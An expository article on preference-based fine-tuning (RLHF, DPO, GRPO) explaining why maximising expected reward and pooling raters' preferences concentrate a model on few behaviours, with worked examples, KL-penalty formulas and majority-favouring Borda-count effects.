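# Keeping several good behaviours or maximising the average in preference-based fine-tuning

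## Preference-based fine-tuning and two meanings of average performance

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a model that already works, such as a language model or a robot controller, using people's judgements of its outputs. People rank two or more outputs for the same task, and an algorithm then changes the model to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

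The approach suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, and trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Developers of language models now combine the method with two other kinds of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right, for example in mathematics. Preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

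The standard methods are designed to raise an average, but a model can score better on average and still keep only one of the several good ways it had of doing a task. If people disagreed about which way was best, the one that remains tends to be the majority's favourite.

### Policies and comparisons

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This distribution is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where Lambert defines it as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt *x*, the action is the whole answer *y*, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that answer. For a robot, the output is a trajectory, the path it takes from start to finish. The reference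 policy, π_ref, is the policy before preference-based fine-tuning.

In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A comparison typically took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores out of ten because people found comparing easier in some tasks, and the answers were just as useful for learning.

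*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the same idea to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of its model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The method therefore improves the typical output, even if it reduces variety.

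### From comparisons to a reward model

Comparisons cover only the outputs that people happened to see. To score new ones, developers fit a reward model, a function *r*(*x*, *y*) that gives each output a single number. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two outputs for the same prompt have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

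$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the algorithm minimises −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen output's lead grows.

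The formula allows for a person picking the lower-scoring output, but only as a random departure from a score that everybody shares. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for plain mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The model cannot represent two people who apply different scores without error.

### Expected reward and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, training can start. The algorithm samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score well. What it maximises is the expected reward, the average score of outputs drawn from the policy, minus a penalty. For a single prompt, with *x* left out of the notation, this is

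$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*). Suppose the reference policy gives two answers half the time each, and training moves all the probability to one of them. The ratio is then 2 and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1 the move costs about 0.07, so it beats staying put only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one frees it to chase reward. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this weight, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

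Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, and it deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". How well it prevents this collapse is disputed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues from the exact solution of the objective that, under common settings, the penalised optimum is itself concentrated.

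*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. At that optimum, an output's reward equals β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

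### Modes, useful variety and noise

A mode is a group of similar outputs that holds a substantial share of the policy's probability. What counts as similar depends on the task. For mathematics problems, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) puts two valid solutions in the same mode when they use the same core strategy, even if the wording differs. For a robot, paths that pass to the left of an obstacle might form one mode and paths that pass to the right another.

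Mode collapse is the loss, during training, of good modes that the reference policy had. The lost modes seldom reach a probability of exactly zero, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny chance. They just become too rare to turn up in practice. The word "good" in the definition matters too. A policy that used to produce right and wrong answers in equal measure and now produces only right ones has become less varied, and nobody should mind. Yu and colleagues separate three changes that all look like a fall in variety:

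- probability moves from failed answers to successful ones, which is simply learning;
- the policy settles on one wording for a strategy, while the mix of strategies stays as it was;
- probability gathers on fewer valid strategies, which alone is mode collapse in their sense.

Their experiments support making this distinction. They trained language models of two sizes with six different objectives, and in all twelve results the model was, on average, less certain of its next word in failed answers than in successful ones. Much of a policy's overall spread can therefore be noise, with good and bad outputs mixed together, and a method that preserved all of it would also preserve the mistakes.

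*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three answers to a prompt. People like two of them almost equally, very slightly preferring one, and strongly dislike the third. One might want a policy that reflects those preferences, giving the two good answers about equally often and avoiding the bad one. Always picking the highest-scoring answer also avoids the bad one, but it discards a good answer for a very small gain in reward.

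Papers differ on which variation is worth keeping. Yu and colleagues don't consider standard wording a loss, whereas *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) counts even a free choice between two synonyms as variation worth keeping. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define mode collapse relative to a population that the model is meant to represent, such as the respondents to a survey. Collapse means that the model's outputs resemble one another more than that population's answers do, and over-dispersion means that they vary more. This definition fits simulated surveys well, but it fits less well where the starting population includes many bad answers that no one wants back.

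Keeping several good behaviours may not matter to someone who wants a document summarised and needs only the single best summary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, agree but argue that the full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is. They add that the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that draw on many samples can do better.

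Developers can easily miss a collapse because the reward curve goes up and every sample looks fine. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no quality score computed on one output at a time will reveal it, since the remaining outputs are good.

### The average over outputs and the average over people

"Better on average" can refer to two different calculations, and either can push out a good behaviour.

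Expected reward is an average over outputs, and it doesn't depend on whether a given mean score comes from one output or many. This is true even with a single user, when there is no disagreement between people. If that user scores two answers 0.9 each, a policy that alternates between them has the same expected reward as one that always gives the same answer, so maximising expected reward gives no reason to keep both. If one answer's score rises to 0.91, always giving that answer has an expected reward of 0.91, compared with 0.905 for alternating.

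The average over people depends on whose scores enter the reward. It arises even for a policy with only one output, where there is no variety of outputs to average over. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) mention an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products by default. Such a recipe may have the highest mean score in a population of mostly meat-eaters but be useless to a vegan. They say that training is meant to narrow behaviour somewhat, because this makes desirable behaviour reliable. But the same pressure also narrows the range of legitimate alternatives, and a slight majority in pooled data can become a strong preference in the model.

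People often disagree when they compare outputs. In the summarisation study of Stiennon and colleagues, hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Korbak and colleagues cite two further studies from 2022, with 72% agreement between annotators in one and 63% between annotators and researchers in the other. These figures are not high, since chance alone would give 50%. On their own, they cannot separate carelessness from real differences in taste, and the right response depends on which is the cause. Averaging is a sensible way to correct for carelessness, but when tastes differ it can produce a score that matches nobody's preferences. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, object that RLHF methods typically assume disagreement comes from carelessness and end up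 "optimizing for the average user".

Both averages appear in one expression. Let ranker *j* (a ranker is a person, or a simulated user, who orders outputs from best to worse) stand for a share *w*ⱼ of the users and give output *y* the score *r*ⱼ(*y*). Leaving out the prompt, the overall average is

$$\sum_j w_j \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_j(y).$$

The inner sum runs over outputs and the outer one over people. Swapping their order doesn't change the total, so the two averages are easy to confuse. The total can rise even when some ranker's own inner sum falls, or when the policy drops an output that every ranker thought good. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons also gives each output one score for everybody, though it doesn't compute exactly this weighted mean.

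### The four-route example

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested their method on Point Bot, a simulated robot that must cross a flat space from a start to a goal. Two rankers judge its paths. Both prefer short paths, but one doesn't care whether the robot crosses certain grey regions, while the other wants it to avoid them. A much smaller version, with four routes and invented scores, is simple enough to work through by hand.

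The robot can take a direct route or a detour, and drive either one cleanly or clumsily. Capital letters mark the clean versions. Ranker 1 represents 60% of the users and ranker 2 the other 40%.

| Route | Probability at the start | Score from ranker 1 (60%) | Score from ranker 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, clean direct route | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A, clean detour | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| d, clumsy direct route | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
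| a, clumsy detour | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each letter stands for a family of nearly identical trajectories, so the reference policy has four modes. D and A are the good modes, and losing either would be mode collapse. The clumsy routes, d and a, are noise.

Ranker 1 orders the routes D, A, d, a from best to worst, and ranker 2 orders them A, D, a, d. Each ranker's expected reward under the reference policy is 0.55. Shifting probability from a clumsy route to a clean one raises expected reward for both rankers. Shifting it from A to D raises ranker 1's expected reward and lowers ranker 2's, and shifting it from D to A does the reverse.

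## Why maximising expected reward concentrates on few behaviours

Expected reward is the average score of a policy's outputs, weighted by the probability of each output. It reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on the top-scoring outputs. A policy that maximises only expected reward therefore produces no other outputs, even those that score almost as high.

### Expected reward without a penalty

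Leaving out the prompt, the expected reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

Expected reward is linear in the output probabilities because each probability is multiplied by a fixed score. Moving a small amount of probability ε from output *y*₂ to output *y*₁ changes the expected reward by ε(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), however much probability either output already has. If *y*₁ has the higher score, each further move therefore raises the expected reward at the same rate until *y*₂ has no probability left.

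In the four-route example, suppose the reward model has learned the average of the two rankers' scores, weighted by their shares of the users. The clean direct route D then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the clean detour A scores 0.88. The clumsy versions, d and a, score 0.22 and 0.18. Moving one percentage point of trips from A to D adds 0.0004 to the expected reward, so the best policy always takes D, even though A scores 96% as much. This policy scores 0.92, while one that splits its trips evenly between D and A scores 0.90.

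When several outputs tie for the highest reward, as in the earlier case of two answers that both score 0.9, the expected reward is the same however the probability is split among them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* for tasks where a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Any policy that gives only correct answers reaches the maximum expected reward of 1, whether it repeats one answer or uses them all equally. The training procedure therefore determines the split.

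In 2022, Korbak and colleagues described this problem in language models and called it "distribution collapse". They distinguished it from two more familiar failures, too little exploration and a faulty reward. Even if training sampled evenly from all possible texts and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the best text. They also cited earlier experiments, in tasks from translation to code generation, where maximising reward made a model's output less fluent and less varied.

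### What the KL penalty adds

The KL penalty changes the optimum. To find the new one, take the reference policy, multiply each output's probability by an exponential function of its reward, and rescale:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A short proof in Dymetman (2026), *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this is the best policy. Writing out the divergence of any policy π from π* and rearranging gives

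$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The left side is the penalised objective. On the right, β log *Z* doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*. The penalty therefore determines how probability is divided among outputs with equal reward, and π* gives some probability to every output that the reference policy can produce.

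Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. The reference policy is the prior, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence. On their account, this is why penalised training preserves the fluency and variety of the original model. How much variety survives depends on the ratio between outputs. Dividing π*(*y*₁) by π*(*y*₂) cancels *Z*, and taking logarithms leaves

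$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The optimal policy divides its probability between two outputs according to how likely each was before fine-tuning and how large the difference between their scores is relative to β.

### Score gaps and starting probabilities

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* uses this ratio to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the penalised problem, so better optimisation will not prevent it.

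Suppose two outputs start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the better output exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, it is only about 2.7 times as likely. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

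If the two outputs have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the ratio stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever β is. A correct answer that started out 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues list equal verifiable rewards as one of the common settings that lead to collapse, because they want every high-reward output to end up with a high probability. That requires more than keeping the modes the policy already had. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, another 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Once training has removed the wrong answers, the two correct ones have probabilities of about 91% and 9%, so the rarer answer is more likely than before but still rare.

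*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "reinforcement bias" for the way each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. It distinguishes this from "selection bias", which means that likelier correct answers are also more likely to be reinforced at all.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar output has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1, but the familiar output starts out about 6.7 times as likely. Under the optimal policy, the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, which is the reward gap of 0.25 divided by the log-probability gap of 1.90. At β = 0.15 the familiar output is still slightly more likely, and at β = 0.10 the higher-reward one is 1.8 times as likely as the familiar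 one.

### The four routes under different penalties

All four routes start at 25%, so only their scores affect the final ratios. The optimal policy is as follows.

| β | D | A | d and a together | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 34.1% | 32.7% | 33.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 59.8% | 40.1% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | 1.8% | almost 0 | 0.92 |

The ratio of D to A is about 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 55 to 1 at β = 0.01. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 removes nearly all the clumsy driving. Reducing it further to 0.01 adds only 0.016 to the expected reward but removes almost all the detours.

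A KL penalty can therefore preserve good behaviours while removing bad ones, provided that β is large compared with the gaps among the good scores and small compared with the gap between good and bad. In this example the gaps are 0.04 and at least 0.66, so a wide range of β works. If quality varies continuously, there may be no suitable β. Korbak et al. and GX-Chen et al. start from the same formula, and their conclusions differ largely because of the size of β.

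For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman calculates that if the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, β = 0.23 gives an optimal policy that is correct 90% of the time. If the reference policy is correct 50% of the time, β = 0.45 gives the same result. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another. In theory, a weak penalty should therefore not reduce variety among correct answers on these tasks. Dymetman attributes the loss of variety seen in practice to the difficulty of reaching that optimum.

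### How training approaches the optimum

Some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty. The split of probability among outputs with equal reward then depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path in a simple setting. Each output *i* has an adjustable number *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and its probability *p*ᵢ is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of all such exponentials. This is the softmax function, which language models use to choose each next word. Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps, with no sampling noise. If *a*ᵢ is the output's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward, their theorem states that

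$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The more often the policy produces an output, the more that output influences the gradient. If two outputs have the same positive advantage, the more common one therefore gains more probability, which makes its next update larger still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to collapse, even among outputs with equal rewards, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus (an extra reward for randomness) or optimisation algorithm.

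If one output is best, the objective leads to a single output anyway, so the conclusion adds something only for ties. Consider answers B and C, which both score 1, and a wrong answer W, which scores 0. The average reward is 1 − *p*_W, so B and C each have an advantage of *p*_W, and the theorem gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_B}{p_C} = p_W\,(p_B - p_C).$$

If B starts ahead, its lead grows, but the growth slows as the wrong answer disappears. It never quite stops. Under these dynamics exp(−*z*_C) − exp(−*z*_B) stays constant, so C's logit levels off while B's keeps rising. In the long run, the ratio of B to C grows roughly as the square root of training time. Starting from 40% for B, 20% for C and 40% for W, the probabilities develop like this:

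| Stage | B | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| When W has fallen to 1% | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| When W has fallen to 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |

Reaching the last row takes about nine times as long as reaching the one before it. C loses most of its probability even though it is exactly as good as B, so Sinha and colleagues have found a real effect. But it is far slower than the exponential divergence they describe, and it requires a worse output. If B and C are the only outputs, both have an advantage of zero and their probabilities don't change. B and C also stay equally likely if they start with exactly the same probability.

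*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that this kind of training converges to the best expected reward. When several actions are tied for best, the proof covers only their combined probability, not how it is split among them. In the paper's example with three actions, the starting probabilities greatly affected how long training took. When the best action began at 5% and a worse one at 1%, training came close to the optimum within 100 steps. With those two values swapped, the policy first moved towards the worse action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

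Switching to the natural gradient removes the drift between tied outputs. This method measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's distribution instead of the change in the logits. Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, study it in continuous time and show that the distribution at time *t* is exactly the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/*t* and the starting distribution as the reference. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities therefore grows exponentially at a rate equal to their difference in reward, and stays constant if their rewards are equal. In the three-answer example, B stays twice as likely as C, so the policy ends with about 67% on B and 33% on C.

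This is a counterexample to the claim that collapse occurs under any optimisation algorithm. It also suggests where the exponential rate came from. Sinha and colleagues say in their abstract that log-ratios change in proportion to the difference in reward. That is true of the natural gradient, but their theorem gives a different rule.

Because *t* matches 1/β, stopping early also works like a penalty. In the four-route example, the natural gradient passes through the β = 0.1 policy at time 10 and the β = 0.01 policy at time 100. Müller and colleagues describe PPO, a standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models, as related to the natural gradient. In practice, PPO follows it only loosely, so the probabilities of tied outputs can still drift apart.

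Adding a KL penalty also stops the drift. Each output's score becomes *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), which falls as the output becomes more probable. At the optimum π*, every output has the same score, so all advantages are zero and training no longer changes the policy. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected reward, but adding the penalty changes the objective. They make a fairer point when they say that the penalty counteracts the pressure to concentrate and needs careful tuning.

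### Sampling noise

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning tasks, draws a group of answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. All the correct answers in a group receive the same advantage. In a group of eight, that advantage is 2.65 if one answer is correct, 0.38 if seven are correct, and zero if all eight are. Once the model has fully solved a prompt, the reward on that prompt therefore no longer changes the model.

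Until then, chance affects which correct answers training favours. Lochab and colleagues point out that even if all the correct answers are equally likely, a small group will usually contain more of some than of others, and the update then favours the ones that happened to appear. They compare this with Pólya's urn, a probability model in which someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back along with another of the same colour, so early luck affects every later draw. In a small simulation, training began with three equally likely correct outputs and ended with only one, and which one remained was arbitrary.

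Once an answer becomes rare, it is hard to recover. With groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than 8% of groups. When it is absent, the update does not act on it directly, and its probability falls whenever the answers in the group gain probability overall.

Simpler algorithms can keep narrowing a model's range of answers even after it has stopped making mistakes. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a basic policy gradient that gives correct answers a reward of 1 without subtracting the average reward. Each update then makes the sampled answer more likely, even when every possible answer is correct. The updates cancel on average, but their random effects accumulate, and the paper proves that the expected distance from an even spread over the answers never shrinks.

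One test of this used a small transformer that had to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training tasks and stayed there, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until it produced only one path for each pair of points. With a penalty, it kept producing many paths but was less accurate on the training tasks.

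Sinha and colleagues also show that a policy can collapse onto one outcome when another is equally good. In one grid task, 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 led to outcome B, with the same reward for both. A policy that used every path equally often would reach A about 83% of the time. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early in training but ended up reaching A nearly 100% of the time.

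They also trained a language model with GRPO and a KL penalty on three kinds of puzzle that have many valid solutions. The trained model found 16%, 32% and 10% of those solutions. The comparison covers only trained models, so it can't distinguish solutions that training removed from ones the model never found even before training.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that sharpening alone cannot explain why some updates help a model solve new problems and others only narrow its answers, because every update sharpens the policy to some extent. If the model solves a problem at least once in eight samples, it would very probably solve it within 256 attempts. Most updates go to such problems, even in the first pass through the data. These updates can do little to extend what the model can solve, but they still concentrate its probability.

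### Models that cannot represent the ideal policy

The formula for π* assumes that a policy can take any shape, but real models cannot. For example, a robot controller might only be able to follow one central path with some random variation. It cannot pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The average of those two paths runs into the obstacle, so the controller does best by choosing one side.

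Language models are much more flexible, but they generate text one token at a time, and Dymetman cites work showing that for some simple checks no such model can match the filtered model exactly. Repeating one correct answer is easier because the model only has to learn the next token at each step. To reproduce all the correct answers in their original proportions, it has to coordinate its choices across every point where the answers branch.

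A small β makes this limitation worse. The objective equals a policy's rate of correct answers minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. As β shrinks, even a small advantage in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety. If the varied policies available to the model make a few more mistakes than the narrow ones, the narrow ones then score higher on the objective.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the first. The easiest way to produce a valid sequence is to repeat one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2, the best policy found in training put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give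 about 49% to the six valid sequences that use more than one symbol.

Dymetman argues that the limited policy could have done better, since other versions of it come much closer to the filtered model. But one of those versions, which minimises KL divergence in the opposite direction, produces valid sequences only 39% of the time. Someone who needs valid outputs might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy. The simulation shows that limited models face a harsh trade-off between correctness and variety, but not that collapse is the wrong choice.

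In Dymetman's simulation, training from the reference policy at a very small β collapsed even when the model was flexible enough to represent the filtered distribution. The strong early pull towards valid outputs made the policy nearly deterministic before it could get close to that distribution. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse, so the order of training mattered as well as the objective.

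### Raters who prefer familiar text

The remaining cause lies in the rewards themselves. Two answers may be equally good without receiving equal scores, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \text{noise}.$$

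The reference policy's log-probability is a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Substituting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum, without the noise, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

When α is zero, equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. Suppose a model starts with a 60–40 split between two equally funny jokes. The split becomes 69–31 if α equals β, and 92–8 if α is five times β. This can happen even when all raters share the same taste.

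Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Answers that were more probable under a base model (one without fine-tuning) tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

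These numbers can't be converted directly into an amount of collapse, because the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. Assuming that rewards use the same scale as the ratings, the exponent would then be about 1.03 at β = 0.1 but 3.9 at β = 0.001, so a weak penalty again makes the effect large.

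It is also uncertain how much of the measured preference is bias. Zhang and colleagues held correctness constant, but an answer can still be more helpful, for example because it is clearly worded or sensibly ordered. If base models tend to assign higher probability to clearer answers, part of α reflects quality that readers have good reason to reward.

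## How pooling people's preferences favours the majority

A reward model that gives each output a single score can reflect only how often each output won when it is fitted to a mixed group of rankers. In the four-route example, suppose each ranker always picks the route they score higher. Ranker 1 represents 60% of the users, so the clean direct route D beats the clean detour A in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces that rate with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The data and fitted scores would be the same if every user slightly preferred D and picked it six times out of ten, so the fit treats a split between two groups as random variation in a shared preference.

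The gap depends on how many people prefer D and how consistently they choose it. The earlier calculations used the mean of the two rankers' scores, which puts D only 0.04 ahead. Comparisons would produce roughly that gap if each ranker's choices varied as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Ranker 1 would then pick D 55% of the time and ranker 2 45% of the time, for a pooled vote of 51 to 49. If the rankers kept these tastes but always chose the option they preferred, the gap would be ten times as large.

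### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as the ranker's identity, that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

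In the four-route example, D wins 60% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the clumsy routes, so its Borda count is 87%. A's count is 80%, d's is 20% and a's is 13%. These counts put the routes in the same order as ranker 1 does, even though ranker 2 represents 40% of the users.

With more than two options, however, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

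| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y comes first, although most people prefer X to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count that reward models inherit. X would win if Z were left out of the comparisons, so the result depends on which outputs people see. The larger group could also make X win by falsely ranking Y last, which would cut Y's count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

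Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and 20 points to each of the rest. Its average value is 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer other content, so the reward model scores it lower.

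More data would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. The two orders agree under some conditions, such as when hidden context adds similar, independent noise to every output's value. The researchers also caution that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, to test the effect of pooling. They trained reward models on the data and then gave them pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. The two groups of raters had answered different questions,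 and a single score could not represent helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

### From a share of the vote to a share of the outputs

The next step is to train a policy on these scores. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* works out the result for two outputs, *y* and *y*′. If a share *p* of raters prefers *y*, the fitted scores satisfy

$$r(y)-r(y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

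Substituting this gap into the earlier formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability × (its vote share)^(1/β). With a 60–40 vote, β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the majority's option is 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely as the other, so it gets 98% of the probability.

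The table shows the majority option's probability for other votes and penalties, again with equal starting probabilities.

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, which raises vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. In the four-route example, both rankers reject the clumsy routes, so the 60–40 vote decides the split between D and A. At β = 0.1, a reward model fitted to these votes gives about 98% D. With the mean scores, the same penalty gave about 60% D and 40% A.

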